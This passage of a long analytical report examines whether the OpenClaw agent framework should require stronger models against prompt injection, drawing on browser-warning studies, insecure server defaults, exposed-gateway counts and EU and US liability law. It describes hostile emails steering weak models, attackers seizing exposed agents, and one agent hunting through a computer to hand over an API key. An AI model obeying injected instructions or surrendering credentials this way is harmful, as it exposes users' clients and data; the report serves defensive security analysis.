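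A framework could use a classifier instead, but someone has to pay for it, and a hosted one raises the privacy problem again. Part of Anthropic's design would help with privacy, because the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the material the agent has fetched. If OpenClaw copied this, the bookkeeper's local model could read her mail while a hosted model reviewed what the agent tried to do. The hosted model would still receive the text of any email the agent tried to send. Anthropic also runs a separate check on fetched material, which she would have to do without.

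### Browser users who turned back

Before 2013, many security experts thought warnings were close to useless, mostly because of laboratory studies. Akhawe and Felt checked this against 25.4 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome, using data from people who had agreed to share it. They counted how often users continued to the page anyway:

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
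| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So most people turned back at five of the six warnings. One reason may be that the first two kinds were almost always right, while connection warnings often appeared because a harmless website had a faulty setup. People who see many false alarms have good reason to stop believing the warnings. The mistaken finding on GPT-6 in OpenClaw's April audit would have given its users the same reason for distrust.

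How often a warning appears also seems to matter. The most common connection error accounted for 56% of Chrome's connection warnings, and users continued past it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6%, and users continued past those warnings 57.4% of the time and took longer to decide.

Part of the gap between the browsers arises because Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record that she continued past one of two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome would record nine of ten, or 90%. An agent framework that remembered an override for one exact model would spare the user from answering the same message every day.

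Requiring more clicks did little to stop people from dismissing browser warnings. Chrome's warning about harmful software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users continued more often. Firefox's connection warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they have to.

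Two of their other findings also apply to OpenClaw. First, users rarely opened the links to further explanation. In Chrome, they clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of connection warnings. Most people will therefore not see the reason for a warning if it is given only in the documentation. Second, people who seemed more technical sometimes took more risks. Linux users continued past 34.8% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against a fake site.

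All six warnings filled the page and kept it from loading until the user made a choice, so they were closer to a refusal with an override than to a line of text. Warnings that don't interrupt the user have done much worse. In an earlier experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 60 people received fake shopping emails. The emails fooled 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning, 90% of those who saw its non-interrupting one, and nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. OpenClaw's audit findings are also warnings that don't interrupt the user.

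### Changing the design instead of the words

Two years later, Google's researchers tried to fix the worst of those warnings. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote Chrome's connection warning in simpler language. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". In mid-2014 they showed four versions to users of pre-release Chrome, with over 4,000 warnings for each version:

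| Version | Warnings at which users turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design on grey | 58.3% |
| New text, new design on yellow | 53.3% |

The new wording raised the share of people who turned back by 1.2 percentage points, and the new design raised it by another 26. After Google released the grey version to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the gain.

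This should lower expectations for documentation. OpenClaw also changed only the text when it strengthened the wording of its advice on weak models, and fewer people see that advice than see a browser warning.

People who saw the new warning did the safe thing, but they didn't understand why much better than before. Felt and colleagues ran a survey with a two-choice question about what might happen to someone who ignored the message while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, compared with 37.7% with the old text, but guessing would have done about as well as the new text.

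The changes that worked did so by steering users, which is awkward for those who want maintainers to inform users and leave the decision to them. Felt and colleagues would have preferred that users understand the warning, but settled for safe behaviour when they couldn't achieve that. It makes no difference to the bookkeeper's clients whether she understood the warning or just pressed the blue button.

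A warning can also drive people away. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a later Firefox redesign whose goals included keeping users safe and keeping them from switching to another browser. The new page has a section headed "What can you do about it?" tinfoil-hat had to ask that question on a forum after seeing Hermes Agent's message about context windows.

### A warning that came with the fix

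*Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono et al., 2018) reports an experiment on programmers, who might seem harder to persuade because they often believe they know better. The 53 participants had to encrypt some text and store a key in Python. Some used the ordinary version of an encryption library, and the others used a modified version that printed a warning whenever their code ran with an outdated method. The warning showed the line at fault and the risk, and included secure code to copy and instructions for turning the warning off.

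The warning appeared for 11 insecure solutions, and the programmer switched to a secure method in 8 of them. In the group without warnings, 22 solutions had the same kind of flaw, and only one ended up secure. Of the three programmers who kept their insecure code, one tried to suppress the warning and two ignored it.

The paper reports the 8 out of 11 as 73%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 94%. The participants and the task were also unusual. Gorski and colleagues sent more than 38,000 invitations and paid nobody, so they got people who enjoy this kind of study, and the instructions described an app whose users might be in danger. Each participant was seeing the warning for the first time, so the experiment can't show how people would respond after seeing it dozens of times.

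Still, of the older studies, this one tested the warning most like a warning about a model. The message appeared while the person was working on the problem, and it was never a false alarm. The fix took a minute or two and cost nothing. Few people copied the suggested code exactly, and five of the eight who fixed their code chose a different secure setting, so the example seems to have worked mainly by showing that a better option was readily available.

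### Which models OpenClaw's users run

Some evidence on whether people follow OpenClaw's advice to use the latest, best-tier models comes from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through a single account. In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page showed that the framework's users had sent 10.5 trillion tokens through the service in a month, using 504 different models. The ten most used, with the two versions each of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and V4 Flash combined, were:

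| Model | Tokens in the month | Place in the company's range | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | 3.03 trillion | Flagship | 600 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.51 trillion | Cheaper tier | 552 billion |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1.41 trillion | Cheaper tier | 428 billion |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.52 trillion | Cheaper tier | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.40 trillion | Cheaper tier, older generation | 284 billion |
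| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.35 trillion | Top tier | 550 billion |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.16 trillion | Top tier | Not given |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.13 trillion | Cheaper tier | Not given |

The cheaper tiers in this list processed about 47% of all the tokens, and no Claude model made the top ten. In the previous month's ranking, OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for about 1% of the tokens processed by the top twenty models.

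Price must be a large part of the reason. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn, so it uses far more input than output. At the November prices, 100 million input tokens cost $200 with Opus 5.5, even at its batch rate, and 60 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But people don't simply pick the cheapest model, since Step 5 Preview, the most popular by far, cost $100 for the same amount.

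At most, the figures show that the maintainers' advice has not made top-tier models the norm among OpenRouter users. They don't show that half of OpenClaw's users ignore the advice, because they count tokens, and a few people with very busy agents could dominate the totals. They also leave out people who connect directly to OpenAI or Anthropic or run a model at home, and they don't show which agents had tools or read strangers' messages. A cheaper tier isn't always a weak model, either. For example, DeepSeek reports that V4.1 Flash outperforms the older V4 Pro.

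Some of this traffic may be deliberate. *The era of the single default model is over*, an April 2026 post by gchlebus, recommends giving bulk work to cheap models and saving expensive ones for the few turns that matter. That makes sense for cost, but it can seriously compromise safety, because bulk work such as reading three hundred emails is also where hostile instructions arrive. The arrangement fits OpenClaw's advice only if the cheap model has no tools while it reads.

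The name patterns in OpenClaw's April checks would have flagged only one of these users' ten most-used models, GPT-6 Luna, and only because the GPT rule was faulty. They would have missed DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is below the 300-billion line, because its name doesn't include its size. A test-based list would be more practical than it might seem with 504 models, because the top ten handled 81% of the tokens.

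The ranking also changes quickly. Step 5 Preview had 5.75 trillion tokens in the November ranking and 3.03 trillion in early December. If that means people are switching models, a warning shown only during setup will miss many of the choices it should cover.

### When the safer choice costs money

A user would see a warning about a weak model only once, or once per model, so she would have little chance to get used to it. That is a big advantage over a permission prompt. The disadvantage is that the bookkeeper might have to spend money or give up some privacy to use a stronger model, whereas turning back from a web page is free and Gorski's programmers had only to edit a few lines. None of these experiments measured whether people will pay to obey a warning, so it would be optimistic to expect Chrome's 62%.

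Maintainers can avoid part of this problem by offering a free safe option. The main button could keep the small model but turn on the sandbox and block outgoing mail. The second option could be a stronger model, shown with its likely monthly price, and a less prominent link could let users run the agent without limits. The bookkeeper could then choose the safe option without deciding to spend money, although she would lose some of what the agent can do.

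Setup is also a poor time to ask, because she is trying to get the agent working and it may not have access to anything yet. The danger begins when she connects her inbox, so the framework should stop her then, and again if she later changes the model. The message should also appear where she will see it. *Listen to Developers* (2020) calls the developer console a central point for information in software development, but someone who talks to her agent over WhatsApp may never open one.

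In the earlier example of 10,000 users, 7,000 could switch to a stronger model for $10 a year. If a warning led 13.6% of them to switch, 952 people would each be $30 better off. The total saving of $28,560 would fall just short of the $30,000 cost of the maintainers' work. If 62% switched, the saving would be $130,200. Both percentages come from people answering a different question, so the true result could fall outside that range.

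Maintainers could test this as Google did, by showing different versions of the message to different users and counting what they choose. Google could do this because many Chrome users had agreed to share usage data. People who run an agent on their own computer for privacy may be less willing to share theirs.

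## What happened when safe settings were left to users

Experiments on warnings mostly follow one decision at a time. Server software provides a longer record because, for years, the developers of several popular programs let users decide whether to secure their installations, and attackers searched for the unsecured ones. A server program can accept connections only from the computer it runs on, or from other machines too. If it accepts connections from the whole internet without a password, anyone who finds it can use it.

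### MongoDB and the ransom notes

Severalnines explains that MongoDB, a database program, used to accept connections by default on every network a computer was attached to. A copy on a machine with a public address could therefore be open to the internet unless its owner had restricted access. About two years before the attacks, researchers at Saarland University found around 40,000 MongoDB servers that anyone could connect to.

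In late December 2016, the security researcher Victor Gevers found a ransom demand in a database that had no password. ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017) reports that the attacks had reached over a quarter of all internet-accessible MongoDB databases by 9 January 2017. A day later, Bonderud (2017) put the number of databases hit at more than 28,000 and blamed "virtually nonexistent security on the part of MongoDB users". According to Krebs on Security (2017), almost nobody who paid got their files back, because rival criminals kept replacing each other's ransom notes. A second wave later in 2017 hit 26,000 servers.

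MongoDB then made the database accept only local connections by default, first in development release 3.5.7 and then in production release 3.6. Users could still open the database to other machines, and MongoDB added a command-line switch for this, `--bind_ip_all`, but encouraged them to read its security checklist first. Co-founder Eliot Horowitz told The Next Web that people now had to turn on networking explicitly (*MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default*, 2017).

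All these reports date from before 3.6 was in wide use, so they can't show how many databases the change protected. The new default limited where connections could come from but did not add a password, so someone who turned on networking and did nothing else was as exposed as before.

### Redis and protected mode

Redis, another database, was open by default, and its creator, antirez, publicly defended that choice in November 2015. He wrote that Redis was "totally insecure" if strangers could reach it, and that protecting it was the user's job. He estimated that 99.99% of uses were inside a protected network, where security features would only add complexity. He also admitted that he favoured users who knew what they were doing over those who didn't, because those who didn't should have read the manual.

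To show how bad the problem was, he broke into his own laptop through an unprotected copy of Redis. He stored a login key in the database as ordinary data, then had Redis save that data over the file listing the keys the laptop would accept. The break-in itself took about five seconds. Attackers copied the method after he published it, and he had to alter the steps in his post.

antirez had already tried a mild fix. The example configuration file limited Redis to local connections, but Redis still accepted all connections if someone started it without a configuration file. He did not expect much from this, because a user who found that other machines couldn't connect would simply delete the line and restart.

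Redis 3.2 introduced a better check, called protected mode. According to Redis, when the program runs with default network settings and no password, it answers only local requests and returns an error to all others. Because protected mode targets only this dangerous combination, it doesn't affect users who have set a password. Redis' *3 critical points about security* announced local-only connections in the first release candidate and protected mode in the second, but said that responsibility for protecting the database "will always be with the operator".

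In 2020, Trend Micro's *More than 8,000 Unsecured Redis Instances Found in the Cloud* showed that the problem persisted. Users could ignore the error messages, open Redis to every network by hand or switch protected mode off. Some of the 8,000 may also have been running versions older than 3.2. Without a comparable count from before the change, nobody can tell whether protected mode prevented most accidents or only a few.

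Containers also caused trouble, because a database in one container often has to accept connections from programs in others. In a discussion about the Redis container image, one participant suggested a variant of protected mode that would accept connections from private network addresses but still block the open internet. itamarhaber had been considering a similar idea and was also willing to drop the address check in containers altogether.

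### Ray and a disputed flaw

Ray, a framework for spreading AI work across many computers, had no login, so anyone who could reach a Ray cluster (a group of computers working together) could run any program on it. Its developer, Anyscale, intended people to run Ray inside a tightly controlled network.

Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* says that researchers at the security company Bishop Fox discovered the missing login in August 2023 and that attackers were exploiting it by September. In November, Anyscale called it "a long-standing design decision" and, TechTarget reports, denied that it was a vulnerability or even a bug. SecurityWeek reports that Anyscale held users responsible for isolating their clusters.

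Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* later found that attackers had broken into thousands of exposed Ray servers. It also found that most scanning tools did not report the flaw because the official record marked it as disputed, so many teams that relied on those tools did not know they were at risk.

Anyscale had said it would eventually offer a login as an extra layer of defence (TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*). It added one in version 2.52.0 but made it optional, so the choice remains with users and there is no new default whose effect anyone could measure. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, still lists the problem as disputed and repeats Anyscale's position that Ray is not meant for open networks.

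OpenClaw's maintainers reason in a similar way when they close most reports of prompt injection without action. They have a stronger reason than Anyscale, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection, while adding a password is routine. But closing a report as expected behaviour can also lead security teams to miss the problem, since they tend to look for listed flaws.

### Eighteen programs, sorted by default

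Single cases can mislead because people remember the disasters. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) looked more broadly, at 25 popular open-source programs that people manage through a web address, and found 18 that could give a stranger control if no login protected them. Nine of the 18 were insecure by default, four had been insecure in older versions, and five were secure unless the user changed something.

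On 3 June 2021, the researchers scanned nearly the whole public internet for these 18 programs. They found about 2.5 million copies, of which 4,221 were open to anyone. Four of the programs build websites and are vulnerable only until their owner finishes installing them. Leaving those out, the totals from the study's figures are:

| Default setting | Copies reachable from the internet | Open to anyone | Share |
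|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 903,311 | 1,134 | 0.1% |
| Insecure in older versions, secure in newer ones | 18,610 | 396 | 2.1% |
| Insecure | 4,675 | 2,068 | 44.2% |

The default can't explain all of this enormous gap. The scan missed every copy behind a firewall, so careful users of insecure programs would often be missing from the table. The programs also do different jobs. Kubernetes, which manages groups of computers, makes up most of the first row, and professionals usually run it.

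The difference is smaller between programs of the same kind. Among notebooks, which let people write and run code in a browser, 3.9% of reachable copies of Jupyter Lab were open, compared with 7.9% of Apache Zeppelin. Jupyter Lab requires a login by default. Zeppelin doesn't, and its rate was still about twice as high. Karl and colleagues reasonably conclude that users rarely change defaults, even when security depends on it.

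Owners were also slow to notice. More than half of the 4,221 copies were still open four weeks later, and only 139 had become secure while staying online. Most of the others that dropped out of the count had gone offline or behind a firewall. But when the researchers put deliberately vulnerable copies of all 18 programs online, someone broke into one within an hour. Over four weeks, the researchers recorded 2,195 attacks, which compromised seven of the programs.

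One commercial security scanner found only five of the 18 problems and another found only three, so a firm that paid for a check could easily have missed most of them.

The study could not show whether written warnings worked. The download page for Polynote, another notebook, warned users to secure it themselves, and all eight copies the scan found were open. But users who heeded the warning may have kept their copies off the internet, so the scan would have missed them.

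### Jupyter Notebook's new password

Jupyter Notebook is the clearest example of a changed default. It needed no password until December 2016, when version 4.3 began generating a random one during installation. In the 2021 scan, 3.3% of reachable copies were open. Very old versions made up less than 5% of all copies but about 80% of the open ones.

Hadoop's developers never changed the insecure default in their software, which spreads data processing across many computers. Its open copies were spread fairly evenly across old and new releases, so people were still installing new ones and leaving them open. By contrast, few of the open copies of Jupyter Notebook were recent versions.

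The change also locked many people out of notebooks they had used for years. A question about this on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, had more than 80,000 views. The accepted answer called removing the password completely "very unsafe" but also explained how to do it.

Some people evidently followed that advice. Karl and colleagues report that most of the open notebooks ran versions released shortly after a password became the default. Their owners must have turned it off. The new default therefore protected later users much better than existing ones, who already had a working routine and wanted to keep it. The same could happen if OpenClaw began refusing small models that people use every day.

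### Counting OpenClaw's exposed installations

OpenClaw runs a gateway, the program that connects the agent to its chat apps and tools and provides a control panel in the browser. In early 2026, several security companies scanned the internet for gateways that strangers could reach, and their counts differ widely:

| Who counted | When | Result | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Over 21,000 | Publicly exposed installations as of that date |
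| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different installations seen over the whole period, on OpenClaw's usual port |
| SecurityScorecard | First 24 hours of scanning | 40,214 | Installations at 28,663 internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard | By 12 February | Over 135,000 | A later total from the same team |
| A blogger using Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Installations that answered around that day |

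The figure of 30,000 comes from Bitsight's daily scans, which Cruz describes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. It is a running total, so fewer than 30,000 may have been online at any one time. The January figure, from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), is for a single date.

The figure of 135,000 comes from SecurityScorecard, whose first published count was 40,214, a number repeated in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* then gave the higher figure "as of this writing", and Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, described it as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. The higher figure probably came from the company's public dashboard, which updated every 15 minutes according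 to SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Users can hardly have set up 95,000 new gateways in a day, so the scan was probably still finding old ones.

Censys's count of exposed OpenClaw instances tripled between January and March, from about 21,000 to 63,070. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) concludes that exposure fell by about 53% after the bad publicity, but it compares the March figure with a different company's total of 135,000. The two Censys searches may not match exactly either, but they are a better guide to the trend than a comparison across companies.

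None of these numbers is a count of agents without a password, because a scan can also find the control panel of an agent that requires a login. SecurityScorecard's share of "vulnerable" installations is a different measure because it includes known flaws in old versions. Infosecurity Magazine gave this share as 63%, and the company later gave it as 35.4%.

### How the gateways became public

Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's default, saying the software automatically listened on every network, including the public internet. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) checked this against the code and found it true only of the container setup. An ordinary installation accepted only local connections. OpenClaw describes the same difference today and says the container exception is deliberate.

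Cruz found that many users had undone the safe setting themselves. They wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cheap server and chose the option that opened the gateway to other machines. The control panel would not work over an insecure connection. Its error message listed two safe solutions, but it also included the setting that would turn the protection off, `gateway.controlUi.allowInsecureAuth`. Users who switched that on still needed a password or token, but Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a".

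Other users put a proxy in front of the gateway. OpenClaw then treated every visitor as local, which could remove the login. The setup screen had shown all these people a warning about the risks, and Peter Steinberger had said publicly, "Most non-techies should not install this."

Older versions were easier to leave open because users could turn the login off completely before the project took the name OpenClaw at the end of January. SecurityScorecard found that 78% of exposed installations carried one of the two earlier names. The last name change came only ten days before SecurityScorecard published its results, so those installations had not necessarily been neglected for long. More worrying, Bitsight saw the number of installations under the middle name, Moltbot, continue to rise after OpenClaw had replaced it.

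MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control panels on 25 January. The researcher read credentials for connected apps from the configuration file, then used the chat window to make the agent run its tools, and gained full control of the agent's container. Cruz tried something similar on his own installation. His first request for the configuration file did not reveal his Anthropic key, so he asked again, and the agent searched the computer until it found the key.

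If the bookkeeper's nephew had opened her gateway in this way, a stranger could have asked the agent directly for the client folder. Even the strongest model would have had little reason to refuse, because the request would have come through her own control panel.

### What OpenClaw refuses now

OpenClaw no longer leaves this to users. According to its current documentation, a gateway that other machines can reach "requires configured auth and fails closed without it", meaning it won't start (OpenClaw). By March, OpenClaw's *Gateway runbook* listed the message users see when this happens, which begins "refusing to bind gateway". The setup wizard creates a token by default (OpenClaw), so most people meet the requirement automatically. The rule also covers containers, which still listen on every network.

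The maintainers had tightened the check behind this refusal on 26 January. The earlier version looked at whether the login mode was set to "none", while the new one looks for an actual password or token. OpenClaw's name checks on models never tested the model itself in this way.

Weak models get much gentler treatment:

| Configuration | OpenClaw's response |
|---|---|
| Other machines can reach the gateway, and it has no login | The gateway does not start |
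| The password is blank or a leftover placeholder | A critical finding when the user runs the audit |
| The password has fewer than 24 characters | A warning when the user runs the audit |
| A small model has risky tools and no sandbox | A critical finding when the user runs the audit |

OpenClaw's audit assigns its top severity to both a small model with risky tools and a gateway without a login, but only the missing login stops the program.

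The password rows show that the maintainers treat login strength much as they treat model strength. They require a login but only advise on how strong it should be. That is probably too lenient for passwords, since the wizard can easily generate a long random token. OpenClaw could refuse short passwords with almost no inconvenience to anyone.

### Comparing a login with a model

A minimum model requirement would burden users much more than a login requirement. A login takes a few seconds to set up and doesn't change what the agent can do, while a stronger model can make the bookkeeper spend more or compromise her clients' privacy. OpenClaw can also check that a token exists, but it may be unable to verify which model is answering.

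The refusal would also achieve less than requiring a long random token, which keeps out practically everyone who tries to guess it. In the Gray Swan competition, the attack success rate was 17 times lower for the best model than for the worst. That is a worthwhile improvement, but an agent that reads mail from strangers would still need other protection.

Attackers can scan the internet for open gateways in a few hours and take over each one they find. They usually can't see which model reads a particular inbox, but they don't need to if they can send the same hostile email to a million addresses and wait for weak models to follow its instructions. The MongoDB attacks showed how quickly criminals adopt a method once it makes money, so a small number of incidents so far would be poor evidence that weak models are safe.

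A sandbox is a much closer match for a login, because it is either on or off and OpenClaw can check it without knowing anything about the model. The record of server software therefore supports turning the sandbox on by default more strongly than it supports requiring a minimum model. But unlike a login, a sandbox limits the agent's work, which gives users a reason to turn it off.

Redis's protected mode refuses only a dangerous combination of settings. OpenClaw could follow that precedent and take the model into account without banning it. For example, it could refuse to run a model that had failed its tests only when the model also had access to an inbox and no sandbox.

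Instructions for overriding the check should be in the documentation, not in the error message about a weak model. OpenClaw's message about insecure connections made the unsafe setting easy for frustrated users to find, and Stack Overflow did the same for Jupyter Notebook. Ideally, the maintainers would add the check before many more people rely on small models with full access, since it was Jupyter's existing users who resisted the new password.

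## Who is legally responsible when an agent causes harm

The developers of Redis and Ray told users that security was the users' responsibility, and had little legal reason to say otherwise. The European Union is now making companies legally responsible for the safety of the software they supply, though it mostly exempts volunteers. In the United States, judges still apply older rules about negligence and defective products. No court in either place seems to have decided whether the maintainers of an open-source framework are liable for harm that results from a user's choice of model.

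### Software as a product in the European Union

Under EU rules dating from 1985, people can claim compensation from a manufacturer by showing that its product was defective and that the defect caused damage. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces those rules. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

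The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can fairly expect, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse. If the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, the claimant only has to show that one is likely. Someone harmed by an agent would therefore not have to explain how its model works.

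However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses:

| What the bookkeeper's agent does | Whether the directive covers the loss |
|---|---|
| Deletes her family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| Deletes her business ledger | No, because the data is professional |
| Sends a client's accounts to a criminal | No, because data leaks fall under other laws |
| Pays a fake invoice with a client's money | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
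| Publishes an attack that makes its target ill | Possibly, if the illness is a medically recognised psychological injury |

The directive therefore does little about the leaks that make weak models with inbox access risky. A client whose accounts leak has to rely on data protection law or national rules on negligence.

### When free software is exempt

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". Putting code in a public repository is not commercial in itself, and the same is usually true when a non-profit supplies the software. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does requiring personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

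A programmer who shares a framework in her spare time is clearly exempt from the directive. OpenClaw is a harder case. Its foundation is a non-profit and charges nothing, but companies fund it and employ some of its maintainers. The directive's general rule for non-profits favours the foundation, but no court has tested that rule because the directive does not yet apply to any product.

The exemption does not cover companies that build free software into something they sell. If a company sells an assistant based on a volunteer's framework, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the framework. A company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially also counts as its manufacturer. A company that removed a minimum model requirement from its own edition of OpenClaw would probably be liable for any harm that resulted.

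### Whether the model is part of the product

Under the directive, a company that sells an agent is liable for a defective component if it supplied the component or consented to someone else supplying it. The company does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others.

A company that lets customers connect any model, and recommends a few, is not automatically liable if one of them is defective. It is liable if it supplies the model or presents it as part of the product. It would probably be liable for a default model too, and might be liable for models on an approved list that the product enforced, since enforcing a list looks more like authorising the models than recommending them. This rule gives companies a reason to leave the choice to users.

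Other parts of the directive support the opposite conclusion. In judging whether the agent itself is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. A company whose agent gives any model access to a shell and an inbox, with no sandbox, could therefore be selling a defective product even if every model came from someone else. The existence of better models would not be enough to prove a defect.

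The company could not avoid liability by blaming the attacker, because a third party's actions do not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that defense would be hard to sustain for prompt injection, which OpenClaw's documentation describes at length.

### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents began on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

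From then on, manufacturers must supply products with a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. The Act does not mention model choice. A commercial agent that by default ran without a sandbox and connected a small model to an inbox would be hard to call secure, but the manufacturer could fix that with a sandbox and tool limits instead of a minimum model requirement.

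Manufacturers must also check the components they build in, including free software from volunteers. The Act suggests looking at a component's history of security updates, searching public databases for known flaws, or running extra tests. A company that built OpenClaw into a product would find many flaws listed in those databases, including the one that let a manipulated model save unsafe settings. A manufacturer that finds a new vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainers.

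Open-source projects have lighter duties. An "open-source software steward" is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit that description. A steward must have a documented security policy and a way to handle vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. It does not have to guarantee secure defaults, and regulators cannot fine it under the Act. A lone volunteer who earns nothing from the software is neither a steward nor a manufacturer.

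The Act can help victims win compensation under the product liability rules, though it does not provide compensation itself. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes the product is defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise.

BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* notes that the Act defines software broadly. But the Act covers online services mainly when a product needs them to work. A company that offers an agent only through a web browser may fall under other EU security rules instead.

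### What the AI Act leaves to other laws

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or certain transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, so filing invoices would not normally count as high-risk. Providers of free open-weight models are also exempt from some documentation requirements, unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that charges for an open-source component or otherwise earns money from it cannot use these exemptions.

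Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems the most consequential change. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two new prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December. The open-source exemption predates these amendments, so a maintainer who relies on it should check the current consolidated text.

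The AI Act regulates companies and does not give victims a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to revive such rules. For now, negligence claims depend on each country's law.

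### Negligence and free software in the United States

In the United States, these questions mostly fall under state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* restates California's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The rule has no exception for people who give their work away. To win, a victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates.

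A bookkeeper's client would struggle to prove all of that against a framework's maintainers, especially if the loss was only financial. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income from the gas company in negligence, because they had no special relationship with the company. The client has such a relationship with his bookkeeper, but not with maintainers he has never heard of.

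Sending the hostile email was a deliberate crime, which is another obstacle to liability because such a crime can break the chain of responsibility. It often doesn't when the crime was foreseeable, and maintainers who warn about hostile emails can foresee them.

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 gives some maintainers extra protection by shielding unpaid volunteers for non-profits from most claims of ordinary negligence. It does not protect the organisation, its paid staff, or a programmer who works without any organisation. At OpenClaw, it could cover someone who fixes bugs for the foundation at weekends, but not the full-time maintainers whom Tencent pays.

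American law also imposes liability without fault for defective products, but only on those in the business of selling or distributing them. A volunteer who shares code is probably not in that business. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, but only for the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* calls the future of such claims uncertain.

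The nearest case about open-source maintainers comes from England. Tulip Trading, a company that said hackers had locked it out of a fortune in bitcoin, sued the developers of the bitcoin software to make them restore its access. In 2023, the Court of Appeal held that the developers arguably owed the company a duty and that the question should go to trial, but the claim ended in 2024 without one.

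### What an "as is" clause covers

OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software "as is", with no warranty, and states that its authors are not liable for any damages. Nearly every open-source licence has a similar clause. If the agent deletes the bookkeeper's own files, the clause gives the maintainers a strong defence against a claim by her, although courts in many American states will not enforce such a clause in cases of deliberate harm or gross negligence.

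The clause does not bind the user's clients, because they never accepted the licence and she can give up only her own claims.

European countries are often less willing to enforce such clauses. The new directive bars manufacturers from excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. Outside the directive, German law limits how much liability a business can exclude in its standard terms, but German lawyers often treat free software as a gift, and a giver is normally liable only for intent or gross negligence. A German volunteer may therefore have much of the protection the licence was meant to give, even if the clause is unenforceable.

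### "The AI did it"

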